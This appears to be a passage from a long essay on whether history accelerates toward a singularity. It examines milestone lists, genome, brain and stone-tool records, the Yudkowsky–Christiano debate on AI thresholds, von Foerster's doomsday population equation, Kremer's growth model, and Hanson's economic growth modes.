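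In his 2025 paper, Modis quotes the passage and responds to it. He argues that people should remember the most important milestones however old they are, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything that important. He adds that people recognised most milestones immediately. This is a fair answer to the worry about forgetting, but list makers can also reduce the number of older milestones by merging events. Modis combines printing, the scientific method and the Renaissance in one milestone, while the internet and AI each get their own. His method assumes that all milestones are equally important, and he has no independent measure of importance to check this.

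### The reply from population

Another reply is that recent centuries really had more inventions because more people were alive to make them. The Deep Freeze 9 post accepts this for the last two thousand years. An earlier post by the same author argued for it, and gave the rate in its title as two breakthroughs per century per billion people.

Population growth alone could account for most of the acceleration in Modis's milestones since antiquity, if the number of breakthroughs per person stayed constant. Modis puts world population at about 150 million at the time of Christ and 2.5 billion in 1950, about a 17-fold increase. Over the same period, the gap between milestones on his list shrank from about 1,000 years to 45, so the rate rose about 22-fold.

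That is evidence that history did speed up, but it does not show that the lists are free of selection. An even spacing predicts a rise of about 40-fold by 1950, which is too much, but the excess comes from the single long gap after 1950. Up to 1900 it predicts a 20-fold rise, and the rate on Modis's list rose by about that much. Population also cannot explain the older part of the chart, since eleven of Korotayev's 27 milestones come before the first stone tools. The post leaves open how much each cause contributed, though its author's hunch was that population was the main driver in historical times and that selection added to its effect.

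### Tests that could separate the two explanations

Milestone lists written in earlier centuries would be the most direct test. If the acceleration is real and follows a hyperbola, lists from every century should give roughly the same end date. If selection produces it, each list's end date should fall shortly after the list was written. The number of events should also differ. Korotayev's formula gives about one milestone between 1600 and 1790, while a list written in 1800 with each event 1.95 times as old as the next would have four or five. A chronology of only 6,000 years would cover enough of the scale for this test, so the list need not go back to the first cells.

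There is little evidence so far. Henry Adams's two dates from 1909 support both sides, since 1921 was close to when he wrote and 2025 was more than a century away. Panov's own method gave 2004 for a list he first presented in November 2003. If the acceleration comes from how milestones are chosen, a later list should give a later end date. Modis's lists from 2002 and 2026 fit that prediction, since a rough fit of Korotayev's type of curve gives an end date around 2038 for the 2026 list, about a decade later than for the 2002 list. But the newer list has only thirteen gaps, and the error in the date is also about a decade.

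Failed forecasts do not settle the question either. The runaway schedule that Modis calculated in 2012 could have failed because the projected end date moves later when the list of milestones is made later, or because a real acceleration had begun to slow.

Measured quantities avoid most of these difficulties because their value for a given year does not depend on whether anyone finds that year memorable. Korotayev recounts that in 1960 von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population, and that it became infinite in 2026, 66 years later. The kind of selection that affects milestone lists would have put that date much closer to 1960. Ancient population estimates may be unreliable, but the way people choose milestones does not explain this curve.

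Selection can still affect the result through the choice of data series. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking online essay, fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and singles out the one that curves toward an end date. One of the five is the shrinking interval between AI releases that amazed people, which is a milestone list on a scale of months. Another is the amount of AI-processed text that a dollar buys, which anyone can check. Even with good measurements, a forecaster who tries enough series will probably find one that points to a singularity, so forecasters should choose the series before fitting a curve.

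## Did brains and tools improve at an accelerating rate?

Biologists and archaeologists have measured three quantities relevant to the growth of intelligence over very long periods: the amount of working DNA in a genome, the volume of fossil braincases, and the number of steps needed to make a stone tool. These records avoid the main weakness of milestone lists, but all three contain little data from the earliest periods, and researchers still had to choose which organisms, skulls and tools to include.

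### Genomes

Total DNA per cell is a poor guide to complexity, because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than people do. Alexei Sharov, of the US National Institute on Aging, therefore counted only DNA that has a function and does not repeat. He plotted this amount for major groups of organisms against the date each group arose, and found that it grew 7.8-fold every billion years (*Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, Sharov, 2006). *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) puts the doubling time at 376 million years. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the growth looks exponential.

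Sharov and Gordon do suggest that the pace rose when complex cells appeared. The largest known genomes of bacteria and archaea, another group of simple cells, imply doubling times of 756 and 1,080 million years, two to three times longer than for organisms with complex cells. These figures also show that the straight line follows only the most complex organisms of each period. Bacteria have had billions of years to grow larger genomes, but most life on Earth is still bacterial or similarly simple.

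The line is fitted to about five groups, from bacteria to mammals, and Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever dispute how Sharov and Gordon dated them in *Life After Earth* (2013). For the first bacteria, Sharov and Gordon used the smallest genome of any bacterium alive today, but nobody knows when genomes reached that size, so the date could be wrong by a billion years. Fossils date the first mammals to about 225 million years ago, while some genetic estimates give 100 million. Errors like these tend to flatten a fitted line, which makes growth look slower than it was.

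The flattening matters because Sharov and Gordon extended the line back to a single pair of DNA letters and dated the origin of life to 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. They concluded that life came from elsewhere. Marzban and colleagues showed that the same data are compatible with an origin on Earth when dating errors are included.

A constant doubling time is hard to defend if life began on Earth, though. If life began at most 4.5 billion years ago and its genome reached the size of the smallest bacterial genome a billion years later, it doubled about 19 times, or about once every 50 million years. Genome growth would later have slowed about sevenfold. Sharov and Gordon reject such a fast start, arguing that early life lacked the cell machinery that later sped up evolution.

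They do say that evolution has accelerated, and that human "functional complexity" now doubles about every 20 years. But the acceleration appears when they switch to a different measure, which includes language, books and computers.

### Brains

The fossil record of brains is best for hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. The earliest hominins had brains of around 350 ml, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), and *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 ml late in the Old Stone Age. That is only about two doublings in seven million years, too few to tell one kind of accelerating curve from another.

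Most of the growth in brain size came late. *Australopithecus*, a hominin that lived about three million years ago, had a brain of about 450 ml, while *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals had brains of 1,350 to 1,500 ml, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). Brain size would have taken about eleven million years to double at the average pace of the first four million years, but just under two million at the average pace since then.

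Researchers disagree about whether this growth was gradual or came in jumps. If it came in jumps, brains should have grown when a new species split off and then stayed the same size. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested this with 285 fossil brain volumes, the largest collection so far. They separated changes over time within each species from differences between species, and allowed for body weight. To account for uncertain dates, species labels and family relationships, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees.

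They found that brains grew relative to bodies within species, and that relative brain size did not jump when new species appeared. Growth was also faster in later species: slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo sapiens* and fastest in Neanderthals. The main weakness is that 184 of the 285 fossils had no body weight estimate, so the team drew one at random from the range for similar fossils. The findings held in alternative versions of the analysis, including one that filled in the missing weights differently.

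An earlier study, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019), also found acceleration. It measured how far hominin brains exceeded the size expected for a primate of the same weight. A model with accelerating growth fitted the data clearly better than one with steady growth. The two studies are not fully independent, since Robert Barton worked on both.

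Brain size appears to have grown in jumps when the same record is read in coarser steps. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* (2026) describes two bursts in relative brain size, one a little over two million years ago with *Homo habilis* and one about 300,000 years ago with *Homo sapiens*, with very little growth in between. It attributes much of the latest increase to shrinking bodies. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also finds long periods without growth, both within regions and across Africa and Eurasia. Püschel and colleagues have the stronger method, because they tested the two patterns against each other, but the answer depends partly on how researchers sort the fossils into species.

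Other lineages show no general trend toward ever larger brains. Today's great apes have brains about as large as those of *Australopithecus*, although their ancestors had as much time to evolve as ours. Some hominins had small brains until quite recently. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 430 ml between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, but still made sophisticated tools. Parrots, crows and whales evolved large brains independently about 20 million years ago, and the ancestors of octopuses did so more than 400 million years ago. None of these increases led to anything like human technology.

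Human brains have also shrunk somewhat since the Old Stone Age, so even the one lineage with clear acceleration did not keep accelerating.

### Stone tools

Stone tools survive far better than other evidence of what early humans knew. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used them to date the start of cumulative culture, know-how that builds up over generations until no individual could invent it alone. They counted the steps in each way of making a tool, such as turning the stone, preparing its edge or switching to a softer hammer. The sample had 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*.

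For comparison, they looked at what is possible without cumulative culture. Chimpanzees, people with no training in stoneworking and experiments with random flaking produced sequences of one to six steps. Stone tools stayed within or near that range for most of the record:

- **3.3 to 1.8 million years ago:** two to four steps.
- **1.8 million to 600,000 years ago:** four to seven steps.
- **Since 600,000 years ago:** five to 18 steps, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

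The result depends heavily on method. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), an earlier version of the study, used 56 sequences and put the crossing point at about 1.8 million years ago, because one site of that age had a seven-step sequence and the best chimpanzee technique had six. The 2024 study instead looked for the point at which tools became significantly more complex than the comparison range. Both versions show a long plateau, and in the 2022 data no sequence exceeds seven steps for a million years after the 1.8-million-year-old site.

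The later rise is harder to interpret because only 12 of the 56 sequences are older than about 770,000 years. A larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complex tool, even if toolmaking hasn't changed. Paige first estimated that progress sped up at some point between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he thinned out the later sites to match the earlier ones and allowed for measurement errors, the possible dates covered almost the entire record, though the last million years remained the most likely. The typical number of steps, which depends less on sample size than the maximum does, also doubled from five to ten. A real rise is therefore likely, but its timing is uncertain.

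Paige's method also assumed exactly one change of pace, so it could not show whether progress jumped to a new rate or kept accelerating. His checklist had only 33 possible steps, so no tool could score higher than 33. The most complex technique in his sample, a way of making blades in Finland about 10,000 years ago, scored 19.

Other measures show less clearly whether progress accelerated. Paige also counted how many of 21 kinds of tools and worked stones were present at each of 1,195 sites. The typical count rose over time, but the highest, 17, comes from a site about 200,000 years old, and he could not rule out a steady pace since the earliest tools. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) finds four levels of steps within steps in the earliest widespread way of striking flakes and six in a much later one. By contrast, *Measuring hierarchical structure across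 hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) finds that the later tradition had deeper structure but fewer rules per sequence.

Stone tools are also only part of what people made. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* that ropes, nets and wooden structures could have come before the rise in stone tool complexity and left no trace. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) lists some evidence that does predate that rise, including systematic bone tool-making by 1.5 million years ago, and fire use and barbed bone points by about 800,000 years ago.

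### Lost techniques

If early humans often lost know-how, progress would have been less steady than a chart of record-setting tools suggests. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for signs that early hominins forgot how to make stone tools altogether. They examined 91 African sites with Oldowan tools, the earliest widespread type, and found four gaps of roughly 90,000 to 180,000 years. None of the gaps was unusually long compared with the spacing of nearby sites. Together with earlier work, this suggests that toolmaking continued from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago.

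The test could detect only a very long interruption. A group that lost the skill for a thousand years would leave no visible gap, and Key and colleagues accept that hominins might have repeatedly lost and reinvented it. They also mention sites where the work is unusually skilled for its age. The work at one site, from 2.56 million years ago, resembles that at sites about 900,000 years younger. The toolmakers there may have developed techniques that later groups did not keep, though a few good toolmakers or good stone could also explain the quality.

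Later traditions certainly ended. According to Key, people in southern Africa made finely worked points, called Still Bay points, only from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago. No one knows whether they forgot the technique or no longer needed it. Skill was more clearly lost in Polynesia. Specialists in Hawaii were still making complex stone adzes about 200 years ago, but Paige notes that few modern stoneworkers can make many of the Polynesian types.

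### How the records compare

| Record | Sample | Span | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional DNA | About five major groups | 3.5 billion years | Roughly exponential, but too few points to rule out a change of pace |
| Hominin brains | 285 fossils | 7 million years | Speeds up, gradually or in steps, then declines slightly |
| Steps to make a stone tool | 62 sequences | 3.3 million years | Long plateau, then a rise |
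| Kinds of stone tool at a site | 1,195 sites | 3.3 million years | Rises, but cannot show whether the pace changed |

None of these records follows the milestone curve for long. In Korotayev's formula, the rate of milestones rises about 17-fold between 3.5 billion and 200 million years ago, but the doubling time of the genomes Sharov and Gordon studied stayed the same over that period. The formula gives a further hundredfold rise between 10,000 and 100 years before its end date, but human brains were no longer growing by then.

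A defender of the long curve can reply that faster processes took over from slower ones, as brains began to change faster than genomes and culture faster than brains. This is a reasonable description of the record, but it means the acceleration comes mostly from switching from one measure to another. It also leaves open whether one cause connects these processes.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Another argument from the same history does not depend on whether progress accelerated. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet humans have far more power over the world. If a modest change in brains had such a large effect, a modest improvement in AI might too.

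The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of this argument, begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the pace of evolution. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, later steps should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but reaches roughly the same conclusion after a longer analysis. The brain measurements are consistent with this conclusion, although brain size is only a rough guide to ability.

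Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the environmental impact. He argues that evolution adds a few genes at a time, so a small change to an ape brain must have opened up many new abilities at once. Brains that evolved for making handaxes and outwitting rivals were also good enough to build nuclear plants. He concludes that AI could also cross a threshold with little warning, and that a system slightly below the threshold might have almost none of the impact of one above it.

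Christiano had replied to this argument in an earlier essay. He argued that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for being useful at science or technology, and that a trait nobody is selecting for can change suddenly when something else changes. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more smoothly. He thought the difference between what evolution selects for and what engineers aim for explains the jump better than some special property of intelligence does.

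Yudkowsky answers that this shows only that AI development might go differently. In his view, the human case still proves that a small change in design can produce very general abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. He also argues that Christiano gives no specific reason to expect AI to improve smoothly, only a general expectation that technology does.

Hominin evolution probably selected for some technical skill. Key cites experiments in which people with stronger grips and longer fingers used stone flakes more efficiently, and argues that tool use may have shaped the evolution of the human hand. This weakens Christiano's premise for humans, though not for chimpanzees. But his conclusion also gains some support, because brains and tools changed over millions of years in the lineage where tools mattered. Living chimpanzees and humans look so different partly because all the species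 in between are extinct. Brains also roughly tripled in size over that period, which is a large physical change.

Humans also gained their power long after they evolved large brains. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but Paige found that its stone tools from before 12,000 years ago differed little from those of Neanderthals, and both typically took about ten steps to make. Farming, science and industry came later, without further growth in brain size. Yudkowsky allows for this delay, saying that people needed additional ways of thinking that did not require new brains. The delay is a weaker guide to AI, because language models learn from knowledge that people have already accumulated.

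Language could have been the threshold that Yudkowsky describes. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, estimated how much teaching 103 Stone Age practices would have required, and identified the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago as crucial for the emergence of modern language. But a 2014 post on the blog Bayesian Investor points out that even a sudden start to language would not show that intelligence jumped, because language might have let many small improvements build up steadily. Stone tools cannot settle this, because dating errors and gaps between sites could make a gradual change over thousands of years look sudden.

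## Why did the hyperbolic growth of the human population stop?

World population is the best available test of whether a hyperbola fitted to history can predict the future. Population has a clear unit, economists have proposed a mechanism for its growth, and the date when the fitted curve reaches infinity has passed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) put that date at Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day, the world had just over 8 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year.

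### The 1960 equation

Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his two colleagues, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they communicate. People can cooperate so closely that humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population may then live better and grow faster. The researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with population size and used historical data to estimate how strongly.

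They found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and left out any that seemed merely to repeat another. The best fit was:

population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

The equation uses the number of years left until an end date of 2026.87. Population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola, with r at about 2 in Ord's equation. In 1960, 67 years before the end date, the population would have taken about 34 years to double again.

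The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. It also forecasts, with mock cheer, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve, because technology has always kept up with population, but "will be squeezed to death".

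"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" made a more serious claim about how stable the end date was. It calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, population differs from the milestone lists, whose end dates tend to fall soon after the lists are compiled.

### How the forecast turned out

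| Year | Population from the equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The equation's population estimate was about 12% too low for 1975 and 12% too high for 2000. For 2020, its estimate was more than three times the actual population. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation was fairly accurate until about 1993.

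The growth rate diverged from the curve much earlier than the total population did. In the 1960s, the equation predicted growth of 1.6% a year, and the population grew by 2.0%. In the 1970s, both figures were 1.9%. In the 1980s, the equation predicted 2.4%, but growth was only 1.8%. The extra people from the 1950s and 1960s made up for this slower growth, so the total stayed close to the curve for a while. In 1990, the equation still gave the total to within about 6%, more than twenty years after the growth rate had stopped rising.

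Researchers disagree about whether von Foerster's "doomsday" paper was meant as a forecast. In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the original paper, published a reflection on it by Javier Birchenall. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reports that Birchenall credits the paper's modelling and describes its early successes and eventual failure. Rocha objects that Birchenall overlooks how tongue-in-cheek the paper was. He argues that von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself, and to urge people to limit population growth before finite resources did.

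Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster, who supported his early career, so he is well informed but may be biased in von Foerster's favor. The text partly supports him, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. But the authors thought such a mechanism would be extremely hard to set up, and they did not predict that birth rates would fall without one.

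Birth rates then fell by about as much as von Foerster and his coauthors had recommended. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). Cohen attributes the fall to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility he says von Foerster did not allow for.

### Why more people meant faster growth

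Von Foerster and his colleagues had a good equation but only a loose idea of why it worked. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism with three links:

1. **More people produce more ideas.** If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions.
2. **Everyone can use the same idea.** A new plough costs no more to invent if ten million farmers copy it than if ten do. Each person therefore benefits from the inventions of the whole population, and technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.
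3. **Better technology feeds more people.** When income per person rises above a certain level, the population grows. The same land then has to support more people, and income falls back. This is the theory of Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until it presses on the food supply.

In the simplest version of the model, land is fixed and output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A / p^(1 − α). If population growth always brings income per person back to the same level, p must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. With α at two-thirds, a value Kremer uses, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

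The first two links make the growth rate of technology equal to g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting this together with the third link gives:

dp/dt = g/(1 − α) × p²

This is Ord's equation with r = 2, so the mechanism produces a hyperbola, with a percentage growth rate proportional to the population.

Kremer tested this on population estimates for 37 periods since one million BC. For each additional billion people, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave more weight to longer periods. Three other sets of estimates also showed growth rising with population.

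The pattern holds much less well over shorter periods. In Kremer's main data, the population grew by about 0.12% a year in the last millennium BC but by only 0.04% a year in the first millennium AD, although it was more than three times as large at the start of the second period as at the start of the first. Kremer attributes later interruptions to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, and expects such shocks to average out over very long periods. That is plausible, but it means the model can be wrong about growth for a thousand years at a time.

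### Regions cut off by the sea

A correlation between population and its growth rate does not show that larger populations caused faster technological progress. Technology might have sped up for some other reason and made the population grow faster. To separate the two explanations, Kremer looked for places that could not share inventions with each other.

Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, flooded land bridges and left several regions almost completely isolated. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people and therefore more potential inventors. The larger regions should then have been ahead in technology by 1500, just after Columbus reconnected the two largest.

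The ranking fits. The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania lacked even some mainland Australian tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance of this order arising at random is 1 in 120.

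Kremer also set the strength of the model's feedback to match the Old World's actual population density, then used the model to calculate how dense each region's population should have been.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
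| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that the populations of Australia and Tasmania would hardly grow. But it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated population of the Americas, and it requires feedback about six times as strong as in the worldwide data. Kremer suggests that poor estimates for 10,000 BC and differences in land quality could explain some of this.

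Five regions are also very few, and they differed in more than size. The Old World had advantages such as more large animals that people could tame and more wild plants suitable for farming. Odds of 1 in 120 make pure chance unlikely, but differences like these could still explain the result. Still, the test counts against the idea that technology advances at the same pace wherever people live. In Tasmania, people even lost the ability to make bone tools.

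### What broke the loop

The third link failed because better technology stopped producing more people. Kremer explains this with a more realistic version of his model, in which population takes time to respond to income. While technology improved slowly, births could keep up, and income per person stayed low. As the population grew, technology improved faster, until births could no longer keep up and income began to rise.

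A little more money leads to more surviving children at low incomes, but fewer at higher incomes. Kremer lists several explanations proposed by economists. When wages rise, parents lose more earnings by spending time on raising children, especially as women's pay improves. Parents also spend more on each child's education, and money passes between generations in different ways. The feedback loop therefore made people richer and so created the conditions that ended it. Kremer's model includes this slowdown, but he published it about thirty years after the slowdown had begun.

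In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, birth rates fall later, and the population grows quickly in between. In the middle of the twentieth century, medicine and sanitation were cutting death rates while birth rates were still high. This is why the population grew even faster in the 1950s and 1960s than the equation implied, just before the acceleration ended.

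The hyperbola would soon have failed even if families had stayed large. It required growth of 3.7% a year by 2000, about as fast as any country has grown through births alone. By 2016 it required the population to double every five years (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Children take fifteen or twenty years to grow up and have children of their own, which limits how quickly people can go around the loop. The equation has no term for this delay, the loop's generation time.

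The curve's close fit over nineteen centuries gave no warning of either problem. The 1960 paper describes its extrapolation as reassuringly short, only 4% beyond the last data point. That was true in calendar time, but over that 4% the curve went from three billion people to infinity, and most of the world reached income levels that earlier generations of parents there had never had. The data described how people behaved while they were poor, so more of it could not have shown how they would behave when they were richer. To foresee the change, a forecaster in 1960 would have needed to study the link between income and births in the countries that had grown rich first.

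### One curve or two?

Population growth may also have changed course before it stopped following the hyperbola after 1960. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero on the date when the hyperbola would reach infinity. Hyperbolic growth is easier to spot on this plot because it lasts only as long as the line stays straight.

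He found a hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000, with an end date of 2030. From 10,000 to 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took about 3,000 years to triple. From then until 1700, it sped up gradually. Yakovenko describes both early periods with one equation:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Here N is the population, and T and C are constants. The first term, which gives exponential growth, is larger while the population is small, but the second, which gives hyperbolic growth, overtakes it as the population grows. The same equation fits the period after about 1700, but with a different constant that makes the second term about four times as large for a given population.

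Without that change, the curve would have reached infinity in the year 3130 instead of 2030, and today's population would be about 0.8 billion. This contradicts the claim about Elizabeth I, because on Yakovenko's figures a perfect fit in 1600 would have missed the later end date by 1,100 years. The 1960 equation also gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, while the estimates in Kremer's sources range from 133 million to 300 million. A larger ancient population would mean slower growth afterwards and a worse fit to a single hyperbola.

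Kremer's tests do not settle whether there was a break around 1800. He found no clear sign of one in his full data, but he found one when he left out the years after 1960. He suggests that people may have become more inventive during the Industrial Revolution. In that case, the loop stayed the same and only its strength changed, which was enough to move the end date by centuries.

Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. His evidence is that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence, because a larger population burns more fuel, whatever caused it to grow. The change also came early for this explanation, since most of the world used little coal until well into the nineteenth century.

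Yakovenko's forecast is weaker still. He replaces the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, while the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His formula is symmetrical, so the population would have to fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. In his own data, the population was 8.06 billion in 2023. At recent growth of roughly 70 million a year, it would pass his maximum in about 2026. He accepts that the peak could come a decade or two later. Another physicist, Sergei Kapitza, had earlier turned the same hyperbola into a curve that levels off and never falls. Both curves look hyperbolic in the distant past, so the old data are little help in choosing between them.

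### Could AI restore the loop?

The world economy, like the population, doubled faster and faster until about 1960. In 2019 the writer Scott Alexander argued that the economy stopped accelerating because population growth did, crediting most of the ideas to Paul Christiano. More output had once meant more food, more people and therefore more inventors. Industrial economies put their extra output into machines instead, and "tractors can't invent things". They have partly made up for this by training a larger share of people as researchers, but discoveries have also become harder to make.

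AI could restore the feedback loop, because a richer economy could build more AI systems, which would do more research and make the economy richer still. Alexander thought this could bring back hyperbolic growth even if the systems were not much smarter than people. AI systems would also avoid the long human generation time, because a company can copy a trained system. He called the argument very speculative and expected some other bottleneck to appear eventually.

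The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the number of inventors drove the acceleration. Kremer's evidence supports this, but if Yakovenko is right about fossil fuels, the fastest stretch also depended on a new source of energy, and more researchers alone might not repeat it. The second is that AI can do nearly all research work. If people still have to run the experiments or check the results, their number limits the pace, however many AI systems there are. The third, which Alexander states as a condition, is that money continues to buy more computing power for research.

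Hyperbolic growth also requires that discoveries not become harder faster than the number of researchers grows. Kremer examined a version of his model, based on work by the economist Charles Jones, in which each advance makes the next percentage gain in technology harder to achieve. The population could still grow hyperbolically, because each gain in technology supported so many more people. The equivalent for AI is the number of additional artificial researchers that each gain in technology would pay for. Economists who model automated research have to estimate this number from data on AI, because it can't be inferred from population history.

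## Is economic history one accelerating curve or a series of separate growth modes?

World output kept growing after births slowed, so the economy offers a longer test of accelerating growth than population does. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised 2000), divides this history into a few growth modes, long periods of exponential growth that were each far faster than the last. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which David Roodman wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), instead fits a single superexponential curve with random shocks.

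### Where the output figures come from

Nobody measured world output in ancient times, so researchers multiply estimates of population by estimates of income per person. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, and growth in output was mostly growth in population. Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, which gives a world output of $1.6 billion.

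The ancient population figures are rough. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) uses error margins from a climate-modelling database: 1% either way for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Scholars' totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the early figures, half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

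Estimates of income can disagree about the direction of change. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that income per person fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000. A method that Brad DeLong used to extend Maddison's earlier work gives a rise from $404 to $494 over the same period. Roodman's series shows a small fall during the century of the Black Death, when Europeans are thought to have grown richer. He filled the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income rises and falls with population.

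There is hardly any data from before 10,000 BC. Hanson otherwise uses DeLong's figures, but for the first two million years he has just two population estimates. One of them, half a million people, comes from a 1984 paper. Roodman found that the land area and population density stated in that paper multiply to 9.65 million people.

### Hanson's separate modes

Hanson thinks of a new growth mode as a small, fast-growing sector inside a slow-growing economy. Most such sectors slow down as they become limited by the size of the whole economy. Very rarely, one keeps its pace until it makes up nearly all of the economy, and total output then grows at the new rate. He suggests science as a possible example, since the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

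His preferred model has three such modes. He adds the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier stage for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed compared with the previous mode | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | About 16 doublings |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times faster | 480-fold |
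| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times faster | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times faster | More than 580-fold by 2000 |

The last row looks wrong, since the world economy has never doubled in six years. Hanson's explanation is that the change from farming to industry was still only half complete. Farming replaced hunting abruptly because the two competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other, so the change to industry was long and gradual. He also tried fitting a sum of exponentials. This takes four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and he admits that the 58-year term is hard to interpret except as a way of smoothing the change to industry.

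Both versions fit the data more closely than a simple hyperbola. Their average errors are 1.7% and 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. But we would expect them to fit more closely, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

Hanson calculates that if the next mode is faster than industry by the same factor as one of the three earlier jumps, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Within about six years of becoming noticeable, such a mode would multiply output by more than all of history had until then. He mentions computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

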